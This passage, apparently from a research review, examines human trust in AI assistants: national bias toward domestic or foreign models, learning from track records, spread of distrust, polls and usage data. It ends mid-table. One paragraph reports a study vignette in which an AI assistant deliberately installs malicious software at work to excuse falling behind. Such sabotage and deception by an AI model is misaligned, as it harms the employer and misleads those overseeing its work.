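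Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they usually chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, theirs was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems. But even if newer models make fewer mistakes, those mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot.

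People who know enough about a subject are harder to persuade of a false answer. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated that a model arguing for a false answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in the right one, but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. An experienced accountant will therefore catch some tax errors that a client would miss. This makes it easier for the accountant to learn which assistant is reliable, although the client may have a greater need to know.

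AI systems could also help people judge when to trust them by saying how sure they are. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers found that people can also learn to correct for misleading confidence. Over 50 rounds with feedback, participants who used an overconfident AI went from 55% to 87% accuracy in judging whether it was right. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions.

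But they learned this from immediate feedback, and the simulated AI's confidence scores were informative enough that an ideal judge could have used them to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. Real models' confidence scores are far less informative. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that, on realistic factual questions, a model's confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time. In one example from the paper, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean withholding more than half of its correct answers too.

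People also use one assistant for many tasks, and its accuracy on one may be only weakly related to its accuracy on another. In the experiment with three tasks, participants who ended one task expecting 10 points more accuracy began the next expecting about 3 points more. At that rate, someone who had come to expect 90% accuracy on pictures would start the next task expecting about 18 points more accuracy than someone who had come to expect 30% on grammar. Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict, since a system that does well at one thing is often good at others. But carryover was a poor guide in this experiment, where the same AI was right 30% of the time on one task and 90% on another.

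Users comparing national systems can appear biased when they generalize too far from real evidence. For example, an American who tries a Chinese assistant on American tax law, where it may well be weaker, could then also distrust it on arithmetic or programming.

Even an accurate opinion of an AI system can become outdated as the system changes. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, observed that a state-of-the-art model could be outdated within four to six months, and that it was unclear how this affects the way trust develops. *Assessing Policy Updates* describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Slow learning is a particular problem because the model may change before the user has finished learning about it.

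These obstacles may affect domestic and foreign systems differently. The accountant checks only the Chinese assistant's answers, so they learn much more about it than about the American one. If both are right 80% of the time, but the accountant expected 50% from the Chinese assistant and 95% from the American one, their trust in the Chinese assistant can rise to 80% while they still overtrust the American one. People can therefore correct their distrust of a system by checking its answers, but not if they avoid using it.

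### Varying the label and the accuracy together

A direct test of whether a track record removes national bias would vary both the system's origin label and its accuracy. Liu and colleagues varied the label but gave participants no feedback on accuracy. Jones, Biswas and their colleagues varied accuracy but used no national label. Neither kind of experiment can show whether people learn equally well from the track records of systems with different labels.

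The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues gave AI and human advisors the same records, so it can partly substitute for a comparison of domestic and foreign AI systems. An always-right record, compared with a half-right one, increased switching from 55% to 90% for AI advisors but only from 45% to 51% for human advisors. Participants noticed that the always-right advisors of both kinds had made few mistakes, yet they rated the AI as more reliable (5.4 against 4.3 out of 7).

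So people can give two advisors different amounts of credit for the same record. But the researchers called both simply "an advisor", and the AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. When arguing for a true answer, human advisors said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Participants may therefore have discounted the humans' successes because of their bad arguments rather than group membership. A study could avoid this problem by giving the same AI system different national labels.

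Another result suggests how a national label could interfere with learning from a track record. In the first experiment, participants who had used the always-wrong model rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. A record of wrong answers can therefore damage goodwill trust as well as competence trust, although the consent form had mentioned deception, which may have made participants more suspicious than ordinary users. None of these experiments tested the effect of a national label, but if people can't tell incompetence from bad intent, the label might influence which one they assume, and they could then lose more trust in a foreign assistant than in a domestic one after the same wrong answer.

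To test this directly, researchers could show American and Chinese participants the same sequence of answers from a single model, telling half of each group that the model is American and the other half that it is Chinese. The model would be right 90% of the time for some participants and 60% for others. The researchers would measure expected accuracy, goodwill trust and reliance before the first answer and after the last. If expected accuracy converged between the two labels but goodwill trust did not, the track record would have corrected only beliefs about competence.

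The experiment would need about 930 people per label in each country, more than four times as many as Liu and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a remaining gap half as large as the one they found in human-like trust. Researchers could also let some participants choose whether to check each answer, to see whether people check the domestic system less.

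## Whether one member's conduct changes trust in its whole group

Companies often replace their AI models, so a model's track record can have a lasting effect on trust in its company or country only if people apply their experience with one model to the next. This spread of trust or distrust from one member of a group to others is called generalisation.

Suppose the accountant initially trusts the foreign assistant 0.30 less than the domestic one, and 20 rounds of good work shrink the gap to about 0.04. The foreign company then releases a new model. If everything the accountant learned carries over, the gap stays at 0.04. If half of it carries over, the gap widens to 0.17, and if nothing does, it returns to 0.30. In the last two cases, a new model every 20 rounds would keep bringing the bias back, even though each track record nearly removed it.

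The effect of an experience also depends on how far it changes trust in other AI systems. A foreign assistant's serious mistake hurts foreign AI in particular only if the accountant loses more trust in other foreign systems than in domestic ones. If the accountant loses the same amount of trust in every other system, the gap in trust between those foreign and domestic systems stays the same.

### One bad partner and the next choice

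Chang and colleagues tested whether one stranger's conduct affects people's willingness to deal with another member of the same group. Of their 1,255 White American participants, 1,215 played as senders in a trust game. Each sender had ten tokens, worth 50 cents in total, and could send none, five or all ten to a partner described as White or Latino. The researchers quadrupled whatever was sent. The partner, actually a computer program, then either gave back slightly more than half or kept everything.

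About half of the senders then chose between a White and a Latino stranger for a second round.

| First partner | Chose a Latino partner next | Chose a White partner next |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Latino | 46.6% | 53.4% |
| Untrustworthy Latino | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| Trustworthy White | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Untrustworthy White | 42.7% | 57.3% |

A Latino partner's conduct changed the next choice by about ten percentage points, and a White partner's by about five. The data are too weak to establish Chang and colleagues' conclusion that White Americans generalise from one Latino to others but not from one White person to others. The effect of a Latino partner's conduct was only borderline significant (p < 0.1), and that of a White partner's conduct just missed the same threshold (p = 0.106). The two effects were almost the same size in the researchers' regressions (−0.45 and −0.42).

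Everyone played a round before choosing a partner, so it's unclear whether bad partners put people off or good partners won them over. Most of the difference came from senders who had risked five tokens. Among them, an untrustworthy Latino partner reduced the share choosing another Latino from 42.1% to 23.4% (p = 0.031). These senders may have been the least sure what to expect, and so learned the most from one outcome. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and they tested six such subgroups. Chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 17% of the time.

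The researchers assigned the second partner for the other half of the senders. For these senders, the first partner's conduct changed the average amount sent by less than a tenth of a token, which was not significant. People may therefore mainly avoid a group after a bad experience with one member, but treat its members much as before when they can't avoid them.

Avoiding a group does more lasting damage than sending its members slightly less. A sender who risks five tokens instead of ten still finds out whether the partner is fair, while one who picks someone from another group gets no such evidence.

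The experiment gives little sign that second-hand information makes up for a lack of direct experience. Chang and colleagues told senders who had risked nothing what their partner would have done with the money. Among those with a Latino partner, this made no detectable difference to whom they chose next (p = 0.932). People who risk nothing may be hard to convince anyway, so this doesn't show that second-hand information is useless.

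### Ten strangers from the same party

In *Member-to-member generalisation in trust behaviour* (Vermue, Meleady and Seger, 2019), participants played one round of the trust game with each of ten strangers. Depending on the version, all ten supported the participant's own political party, all ten supported an opposing party, or their politics were unknown. The responses were programmed so that the first three partners returned 45% to 60% of the tripled money, the next two returned nothing, and the last five were generous again.

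The first study involved 135 British students, and the opposing party was the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which students in a pilot survey disliked.

| Partners' politics | Return expected from the first partner | Tokens sent to the first partner (out of 10) | Average increase per new partner, first four partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party | 54% | 5.9 | 0.22 |
| Unknown | 45% | 4.5 | 0.39 |
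| UKIP | 19% | 2.6 | 0.86 |

These trends imply that the students initially sent about 3.2 fewer tokens to UKIP partners than to partners from their own party. By the fourth partner, whom they had never dealt with before, the gap had fallen to about 1.3. For the rest of the game, the partner's party made no significant difference to how much they sent. So dealing with a few fair members of a disliked group can apparently increase trust in the next member.

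The learning rule can explain these results. The fair partners returned about as much as students expected from their own party and far more than they expected from UKIP supporters, so trust in UKIP supporters had the most room to rise. Vermue and colleagues had expected experiences with an outgroup to spread more, because people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, but the learning rule doesn't need that assumption to explain the results.

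The second study involved 226 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. They initially sent 6.3 tokens to members of their own party, 4.9 to members of the other party and 5.0 to people whose politics they did not know. Trust rose after they dealt with fair partners in all three versions, but no faster for the opposing party.

In both studies, untrustworthy partners affected trust in the next stranger more than fair ones did. The amount sent fell by 0.81 tokens per untrustworthy partner in the first study and 0.51 in the second, while fair partners initially raised it by 0.49 and 0.18. Surprise may explain this too, since returning nothing is much further from what most people expect than returning half. Vermue and colleagues add that cutting investments after a betrayal prevents losses, while raising them after a success only adds to gains.

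Americans who identified strongly with their party reacted more to betrayal by its members (a fall of 1.05 tokens per partner) than to betrayal by people whose politics were unknown (0.32). Strong loyalty may make disappointment worse. But this result came from splitting the sample in half after the original test was only borderline significant, and the fall for the opposing party (0.63) was not clearly different from either figure.

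It's also unclear how much this spread depended on group membership. Participants who knew nothing about their partners' politics also adjusted their trust, so people may have been learning what players of this game are like. Each participant met only one kind of partner, and the researchers did not check whether a UKIP supporter's conduct also changed trust in supporters of other parties. The German experiment used only nine new Arab faces, so it could not settle the question either.

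### When a new partner comes from a group with a bad name

People can also apply a group's reputation to a new member. Pärnamets, Granwald and Olsson (2018), in *Building and Dismantling Trust*, tested how long that influence lasts. In the first stage, 74 participants played with a series of strangers in blue or yellow shirts. They knew a computer controlled these partners but had been told its decisions came from an earlier study. Partners in one colour repaid trust 75% of the time, and those in the other 25%. Participants came to trust the better group in 76% of rounds and the worse one in 45%.

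They then played 12 rounds with each of four new people, two from each group. Of the two from each group, one behaved like their own group and the other behaved like the opposite group.

In the first round, participants trusted newcomers from the better group 89% of the time and newcomers from the worse group 66%. This 23-point gap mostly disappeared as participants learned about each person. Over all 12 rounds, they trusted fair partners 78% of the time if they came from the better group and 72% if they came from the worse one. For unfair partners, the figures were 43% and 41%.

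Pärnamets and colleagues conclude that people quickly set aside what they know about a group once they can observe the individual. The large drop in the gap fits that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the group stopped mattering altogether. Their test for a remaining effect was inconclusive (Bayes factor of 1.31). Participants also rated the fair partner from the worse group slightly less trustworthy than the fair partner from the better group (1.5 against 2.2 on a scale from −5 to +5), though the evidence for this difference was weak.

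Participants trusted newcomers from the worse group 66% of the time, even though they had trusted that group in only 45% of earlier rounds. They may have done this because they expected to meet the same person again. On average, trusting someone who repays 25% of the time loses 5 points compared with keeping the points, while finding someone who repays 75% of the time gains 5 points in every later round. Players who kept their points got no feedback, so they had to trust a newcomer to find out whether that person would repay.

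This may help explain why Chang's participants were more cautious. They played only one round with each stranger, so they had nothing to gain from finding a good partner. AI users are in some ways more like the participants in the shirt experiment, since it is easy to try a new assistant on a harmless question and a good one can be useful for months. But people don't have strong feelings about shirt colours, and a group's reputation could be harder to overcome when they feel loyal to one country or afraid of another.

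### From one algorithm to the next

An AI system's group could be its company's models, its country's models or AI as a whole. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people, run before ChatGPT came out. In a typical study, participants read that either an algorithm or an employee of one American state had miscalculated residents' benefits. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another state's algorithm or employee was to make wrong calculations.

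In the first study, the average rating was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second employee. The same pattern appeared among people who worked or had trained in technology. Participants also saw algorithms as more alike than people are. Longoni and colleagues argue that this is why participants generalised more from an algorithm's failure.

Every group that rated the second algorithm in these comparisons had read about a failure, so some of the difference could come from a general belief that algorithms make more mistakes than people. The third study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Some of its participants also read that different contractors trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had very little in common. These participants gave the second algorithm an average rating of 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who did not read this. Their rating was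 no longer significantly higher than the rating for a person (4.45).

This suggests that people generalise less between AI systems if they know the systems have different makers. But participants also read that the algorithms were so different that it would be hard to group them, so merely knowing that OpenAI and DeepSeek are separate companies might have less effect.

In a later study, participants generalized failures less from one brand to another (4.21) than from one algorithm to another (5.14). But they thought people were mostly responsible for the brand's mistakes, so the result doesn't show what happens when both brands sell AI.

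Distrust of this kind could also lead people to avoid services that use algorithms. After reading about a failure, people said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits if their own state used an algorithm than if it used a person. But some of them may simply prefer to deal with a person.

### Judging all AI by one assistant

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied deliberate wrongdoing rather than mistakes. Some American participants read about an assistant that installed malicious software at work to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, while others read about an assistant that installed ordinary software. The assistant was either an AI or a human. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and its group were to do immoral things, such as breaking the law.

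In the first study, 720 participants rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second, 684 participants rated all AIs and all humans after a story about an assistant called Ezal. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the immoral act than after the ordinary one. The last column is the group's increase divided by the assistant's.

| Assistant in the story | Group rated | Increase for the assistant | Increase for the group | Share carried over |
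|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| Ezal, an AI | AIs in general | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Ezal, a human | Humans in general | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

The "double standard" comes from the second study, where one AI's act clearly damaged the reputation of all AIs but one human's act had no detectable effect on humanity's reputation. In the first study, the increases for chatbot assistants and human assistants did not differ significantly (p = 0.07).

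The name could mislead, because even after reading about Ezal's wrongdoing, participants rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). Their opinion of AIs was just easier to change. This may be reasonable, since most people have known hundreds of humans and have little evidence about how AI systems behave. Manoli and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and also that people may see AIs as more alike than humans are.

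These ratings are closer to goodwill trust than to competence trust, but they don't directly measure trust or reliance, and participants had nothing at stake. An assistant that sabotages its employer is also very different from one that gets a tax rule wrong, and an honest mistake might have less effect on how people see other AI systems.

The kind of mistake could matter as well. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people treat an AI's failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence of how well it performs overall. If so, an assistant that miscounts the days in a month could lose more of the accountant's trust on tax law than one that misreads an obscure exemption. The accountant would then be generalising from one task to another, which could happen without affecting trust in other systems.

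### The same maker, the same country or all AI

Longoni and colleagues showed that people generalise from one agency's algorithm to another's, and Manoli and colleagues that they generalise from one AI to chatbots and to AI as a whole. Neither team compared systems from the same company or country with systems from different ones, so their results don't show that a Chinese model's failure lowers trust in other Chinese models more than in American ones.

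If distrust spreads equally to all AI, a scandal at a foreign company could also reduce users' trust in domestic companies. If people group AI by country, the result depends on how similar they think each country's models are. An American who distinguishes between American companies but thinks of "Chinese AI" as one thing might blame an American failure on a single company and a Chinese failure on the whole country. Their trust in Chinese AI would then fall further than their trust in American AI, even if both countries' models failed equally often.

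To test whether distrust spreads, researchers would need to show people a failure by a model labeled Chinese or American, then measure their trust in another model from the same company, a model from a different company in the same country, and a model from the other country. They would also need a control group that saw no failure, to separate distrust caused by the failure from distrust people already had.

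## Surveys and usage data on trust in domestic and foreign AI

Most of the experiments with national labels tested a few hundred people on an invented chatbot or a robot. Surveys cover far more people and real products, and usage data show what people do with those products. But neither involves randomly assigning people a nationality or an assistant, which makes it harder to tell whether a preference for domestic AI is a bias.

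### Whose models people trust

The broadest survey is a poll published in June 2026 by the London consultancy Public First. It covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. People trusted models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Chen (2026), in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, gives the poll's overall ranking by net trust, the percentage of people who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them. Japan came first at +22, the United States second at +16, and China tenth at −8.

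Net trust doesn't show how many people have no opinion. A score of +22 could mean that 60% of people trust a country's models and 38% distrust them, or that 30% do and 8% don't. The Next Web reports that China drew both strong trust and strong distrust, so its score reflects disagreement more than indifference. Japan's lead could come partly from people who know nothing about Japanese models and have no reason to distrust them.

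If these totals include people's ratings of their own country's models, the ranking favours the United States over China, because the survey included Americans but not Chinese people. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap. If all 15 countries have equal weight and Americans gave American models a net score of +60, leaving out the American respondents would lower the American score from +16 to about +13, which is still 21 points above China's.

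Most of the gap in trust between American and Chinese models comes from people who belong to neither country. A Brazilian who trusts an American model more than a Chinese one isn't obviously favouring their own group. Opinion in such countries also provides a baseline for Americans' distrust of Chinese models. If Americans are about as distrustful as Brazilians, their distrust probably has little to do with ingroup bias. Much greater distrust among Americans would make ingroup bias a better explanation, although Americans could also have more to fear from Chinese data collection than Brazilians do.

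The finding that people trust their own country's models first is closer to what ingroup bias would predict, but it is odd for some of these countries. The 15 include Poland, Singapore, Indonesia and Nigeria, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. None of these four has an assistant nearly as famous as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. A Nigerian who says they trust Nigerian models most may never have used one. In that case, their answer reflects a prior and is not evidence about the effect of a track record.

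That prior could still be sensible. According to The Next Web, over three in four people in the poll thought it important that their data stay at home. A domestic system is more likely to keep it there, so someone with this concern could trust a domestic model more without believing that it gives better answers.

### Trust in models and the image of the country

People who have never used a country's AI models may judge them by their opinion of the country. Japan's first place fits this explanation, since Japan has a good reputation but no assistant that people use worldwide. Japan was also the most trusted foreign country in the Lowy Institute's *Trust in global powers*, an Australian poll that wasn't about AI. In that poll, 87% of Australians trusted Japan to act responsibly in the world, while only 17% trusted China, down from 52% six years earlier. If trust in AI follows the country's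 image, it could fall this far even if the AI worked just as well.

But a country's general popularity can't easily explain why American models did so much better than Chinese ones. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) draws on a spring 2026 survey of people in 36 countries besides the United States. One might have expected these more positive views of China to help Chinese models.

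The choice of countries could explain some of this. Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) reports that nine in ten Pakistanis see China favourably, compared with 11% of Japanese people, and that views of China tend to be more negative in wealthier countries. Public First's 15 countries include at least eight wealthy ones. A poll with more countries like Pakistan might have given Chinese models a positive score.

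People can also like a country while worrying about its government. Pew Research Center found that more people thought the American government respected its people's freedoms than thought the Chinese government did. Someone about to type private information into a chatbot might care more about whether a government respects freedoms than about which country they like better. This concern would lower goodwill trust in Chinese models but not competence trust, which is the pattern in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

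### Which country people think is ahead

Public First also asked which country leads in AI. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reports that more people named China than the United States in 11 of the 15 countries. The exceptions were the United States itself, Japan, India and Vietnam. The Next Web describes the result as a clear majority for China in each of the 11 countries, which is wrong for at least some of them. According to figures in Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*, China came first with less than half of the answers in Britain (44%, against 26% for the United States), Canada (40% against 27%) and Mexico (49% against 36%).

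Together, the two results suggest that many people think China makes very capable AI but still wouldn't trust it. This only loosely resembles the distinction between competence trust and goodwill trust. A person can believe that China is ahead because it trains more engineers or releases cheaper models, without having a view on whether a Chinese assistant would answer a tax question correctly.

Americans gave very different answers to Public First and to the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

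| Answer given by Americans | Public First | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is ahead | 51% | 12% |
| China is ahead | 24% | 36% |
| The two are about equal | Apparently not an option | 18% |
| Don't know or not sure | 25% | 33% |

The answer options explain some of the conflict between the two polls. Public First's three figures add up to 100%, so its respondents apparently could not say that the countries were level. Pew's respondents could, but if everyone who did had chosen the United States instead, its share would have been only 30%, still behind China's. Pew's undecided share was also eight points higher than Public First's. Adding those eight points would bring the United States to 38%, 13 points below its share in Public First's poll. To close that gap, about one American in eight would have to name China in Pew's poll and the United States in Public First's.

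The wording may have had this effect. Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, whereas Dahlkamp describes Public First's respondents as naming the dominant AI superpower. Americans asked about dominance may think of the companies whose products they see everywhere, which are mostly American, while those asked which country is more advanced may think of news stories about Chinese breakthroughs.

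The two polls may also have reached different kinds of people, though a difference in AI use wouldn't explain their conflicting results. Pew uses a standing panel that represents American adults. For a British poll from January 2026, Public First surveyed people online and weighted the answers to match the population (*New polling for Tools for Humanity*). If it did the same in the United States, its sample may have contained more people who use AI. But in Pew's survey, 36% of chatbot users also said China was more advanced, and only 16% said the United States was.

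Part of the difference therefore remains unexplained. Many Americans probably have no settled opinion on this question, and small differences in how pollsters ask it may change their answers. Neither figure is a reliable measure of how much Americans favour their own country's AI.

Comparisons within one poll are safer because everyone answered the same question. Americans were about twice as likely as Canadians or Britons to tell Public First that the United States was ahead. Favouritism towards their own country could explain this, but majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam also said the United States was ahead. In Pew's survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead (54% against 34%), and to say that it did lead (17% against 9%). National feeling may therefore influence beliefs about capability, but even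 among Republicans, 30% thought China was more advanced.

### Trust in a regulator is a separate matter

Pew Research Center has also asked people whether they trust various governments to regulate AI effectively. The table shows the median percentage of people across countries who said they did. The 2025 figures come from *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) and the 2026 figures from *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026).

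| Trusted to regulate AI | 25 countries, 2025 | 12 other countries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

Pew surveyed different countries in the two years, so the table does not show that trust in China rose. Many in the first survey were wealthy, and most in the second were middle-income countries, where people tend to see China more favourably.

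In half of the 12 countries, people trusted their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted China, the United States or the EU. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country, compared with roughly four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of people in the United States trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest share was 81%, in Singapore.

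Low trust in these surveys can reflect uncertainty rather than distrust. In Sri Lanka, 76% of people who had heard or read a lot about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 44% of those who had heard less. Pew Research Center notes that in most places with this pattern, people who know less about AI are more likely to say they are unsure.

People also tend to trust a country to regulate AI if they like the country in general. In Peru, 57% of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. Few Peruvians can know much about Chinese AI law, so many respondents were probably giving their opinion of China itself.

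None of this measures trust in a model. A person could trust the EU to write good rules and never use a European chatbot, or trust an American assistant because they have used it every day for two years, while having no confidence in the American government's ability to regulate it. Low trust in a regulator might also reduce trust in domestic AI, since users who think nobody is supervising the companies have more reason to worry about how those companies handle private data.

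Researchers have asked people in both China and the United States about their trust in AI regulators. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, who ran parallel surveys on the global governance of AI. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least. A low opinion of China shared by both countries can't explain this result, because Chinese respondents trusted their own government most. It might explain the result from Liu and colleagues, who sampled only Americans. People might be less partisan about a product they can try for themselves.

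### Chinese users who know both kinds of AI

Trust in a government may affect trust in the AI systems made under its laws. Huang and colleagues examined this among the 405 Chinese users who rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT between February and April 2025. The users trusted DeepSeek more, by 0.38 standard deviations on affective trust and 0.13 on cognitive trust. Both differences were larger among people who trusted the Chinese government more, including its handling of AI.

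The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the researchers' statistical model predicts for people whose trust in government is one standard deviation below or above average.

| Trust in government | Kind of trust in the AI | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Cognitive | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Higher | Cognitive | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Lower | Affective | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
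| Higher | Affective | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

Among people with lower trust in government, DeepSeek's advantage almost disappears. But "lower" here means a score of about 2.9 out of 5, just under the midpoint and closer to neutral than hostile. The study therefore provides little evidence about Chinese users who actually distrust their government, and they might prefer ChatGPT.

People with more trust in the government also gave ChatGPT higher ratings. They favoured the domestic system without marking down the foreign one, much as players in one-shot games tend to favour their own group without penalising others. The higher ratings may also arise because some people agree with most statements in a questionnaire, whatever the subject. That would raise every rating in the table, but it wouldn't by itself explain why DeepSeek's ratings rose more than ChatGPT's.

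Huang and colleagues argue that people see AI systems through their beliefs about institutions, and that for those who trust the government, a domestic system becomes an extension of national identity. Ordinary privacy concerns could also explain why trust in the government goes with trust in domestic AI. A user who thinks the government enforces its data laws has a reason to believe that private information is safer with DeepSeek, while a user who fears that officials will read their conversations has a reason to prefer a company outside the government's reach. Both would care about who can see their data and would differ only in their beliefs about the government. They could act on those beliefs, right or wrong, without any special liking for Chinese products.

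DeepSeek and ChatGPT differ in language, content filtering and ease of access, so comparing their ratings isn't a clean test of bias. The ratings also reflect what people think of the two companies. All respondents had used at least one domestic and one international AI product in the previous three months. This excluded people who distrusted foreign AI too much to try it, so the gap could be larger among Chinese people in general. Respondents also didn't need to have used ChatGPT itself, so some may have rated it by reputation.

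Most respondents were young, and the students' average age was 19. The researchers found no significant difference between students' and non-students' ratings, which is somewhat reassuring, but that doesn't make the sample representative of China.

The order of the questions may have strengthened the link with trust in government. Respondents answered eight questions about the government and the Communist Party, such as whether officials dealing with AI are trustworthy, before rating DeepSeek and then ChatGPT. Someone who has just praised the government may feel more warmly towards a Chinese product than they otherwise would. Huang and colleagues could have checked this by asking half of the respondents about the assistants first.

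Huang and colleagues collected all their data in one short period, soon after DeepSeek became famous, so the study also can't show whether experience had widened or narrowed the gap. They asked people whether they had trusted each system before using it and what they thought of its past performance. Comparing these answers might have given a rough idea of how trust had changed, although people don't reliably remember their past opinions. But the researchers report only overall scores for each kind of trust, so readers can't make the comparison.

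### People use systems they say they distrust

In the Public First poll, 19% of people outside the United States said they did not trust American models, but The Next Web reports that most of them were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Some Americans also use chatbots while distrusting AI companies in general. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 49% used chatbots and 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly. Even if all of the 51% who did not use chatbots distrusted the companies, at least 8% of Americans must both use chatbots and distrust the companies, and the true figure is probably much higher.

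This is reasonable, because many uses of a chatbot put nothing at risk. The accountant could distrust the Chinese assistant with client data and still ask it for a soup recipe. Some people also have no better alternative, because their country has no strong assistant of its own and refusing all foreign AI would leave them with very little.

Use of a foreign system can also depend on who operates it. In a 2025 survey by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, 71% of American respondents were open to using Chinese models, but more than half of all respondents would use one only if it ran on servers outside China. This is possible because several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish models that other firms can run on their own computers without sending users' data to the Chinese company.

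People who set this condition seem to object mainly to where their data go, a practical and often reasonable concern. To separate that concern from bias, researchers could compare how willing these people are to paste a client's finances into a Chinese model and an American model on the same American server. If data are their only worry, they should be equally willing. If they still hesitate over the Chinese model, they either have another worry, such as censorship or hidden flaws, or simply don't want to use a Chinese product. However, the survey measured what people said they were open to, and some of them may never have made such a choice.

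Many people choose a domestic AI system for reasons other than trust. It may be the only one they can reach without a VPN or pay for with a local bank card. It may be better at their language, or their employer may require data to stay in the country. Usage data would therefore show a preference for domestic AI even among people who would trust a foreign system just as much.

The American research organisation RAND found that Chinese chatbots' share of AI chatbot traffic rose from 3% to 13% in two months. Worldwide trust in China is unlikely to have grown that much in the same period. A capable free product and heavy news coverage are more plausible causes, and some visitors probably came out of curiosity and never returned.

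The Chinese share of visits can also rise without anyone abandoning American systems. If visits to Chinese systems grew from 3 to about 14.5 while visits to all other systems stayed at 97, the Chinese share would rise from 3% to 13%. This could happen if existing ChatGPT users also tried DeepSeek, or if people who had never used a chatbot started with DeepSeek because it was free. The share would be the same in both cases, but only the first group could compare the two systems' track records.

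Bans and blocked websites distort the figures in the other direction. If the accountant's firm blocks Chinese assistants on its computers, the accountant will be counted as a user of American AI, whatever they think of the alternative. In China, where people need VPNs or mirror services to reach ChatGPT, low use is weak evidence of how many would choose it if it were as easy to open as DeepSeek. A VPN can also make a visit from Shanghai appear to come from Singapore, so traffic counts by country are least reliable where access is most restricted. A ban can also keep people who have a low opinion of foreign AI from using it for the few weeks that might change their minds.

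## Loyalty to an AI company among its users and its staff

People may also favour an AI company because they are its customers or employees. There is much less evidence on this than on nationality, and most of it comes from opinion polls and social media posts rather than experiments. Customers and employees need to be considered separately, because a customer may be attached to a brand they chose, while an employee also has inside knowledge of the models and a financial interest in the company.

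Someone who has had good answers from ChatGPT for two years has a fair reason to trust it more than an assistant they have never used, but that is no reason to rate the same answer higher just because it has ChatGPT's name on it.

### What a company's name is worth

The simplest test shows people the same answers with and without the company's name. Suppose the accountant uses ChatGPT every day and rates an unlabelled tax answer 6 out of 10. The rating rises to 7 when the answer is labelled ChatGPT and falls to 5 when it is labelled Gemini, Google's assistant. As with national labels, this shows loyalty only if daily Gemini users favour the Gemini label. Otherwise, ChatGPT may simply have the better reputation.

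A choice experiment registered in the United States, with data collection planned for January to April 2026, comes fairly close to this test. The planned sample is about 5,000 adults. Those who have used AI assistants or are interested in them choose ten times between hypothetical services. Half the participants see only services called ChatGPT or Gemini, which vary in performance (60 to 90 out of 100), usage limits and monthly price. The other half also see a government assistant, sometimes described as powered by Google and OpenAI.

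The registration describes a plan and contains no results. The choices could show how many points of performance ChatGPT's name is worth to people, but only on average. To find loyalty, the researchers would have to compare each company's existing users. Regular ChatGPT users may also ignore the stated scores because they already have an opinion of how good it is.

### Trust in named companies

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents surveys by the polling company Morning Consult, which asked Americans whether they trusted each brand to do the right thing. This wording is closer to goodwill trust than to competence trust. The table shows the answers from March and April 2026 and the change in net trust over the year to April.

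| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | +6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | +21 | −0.6 |
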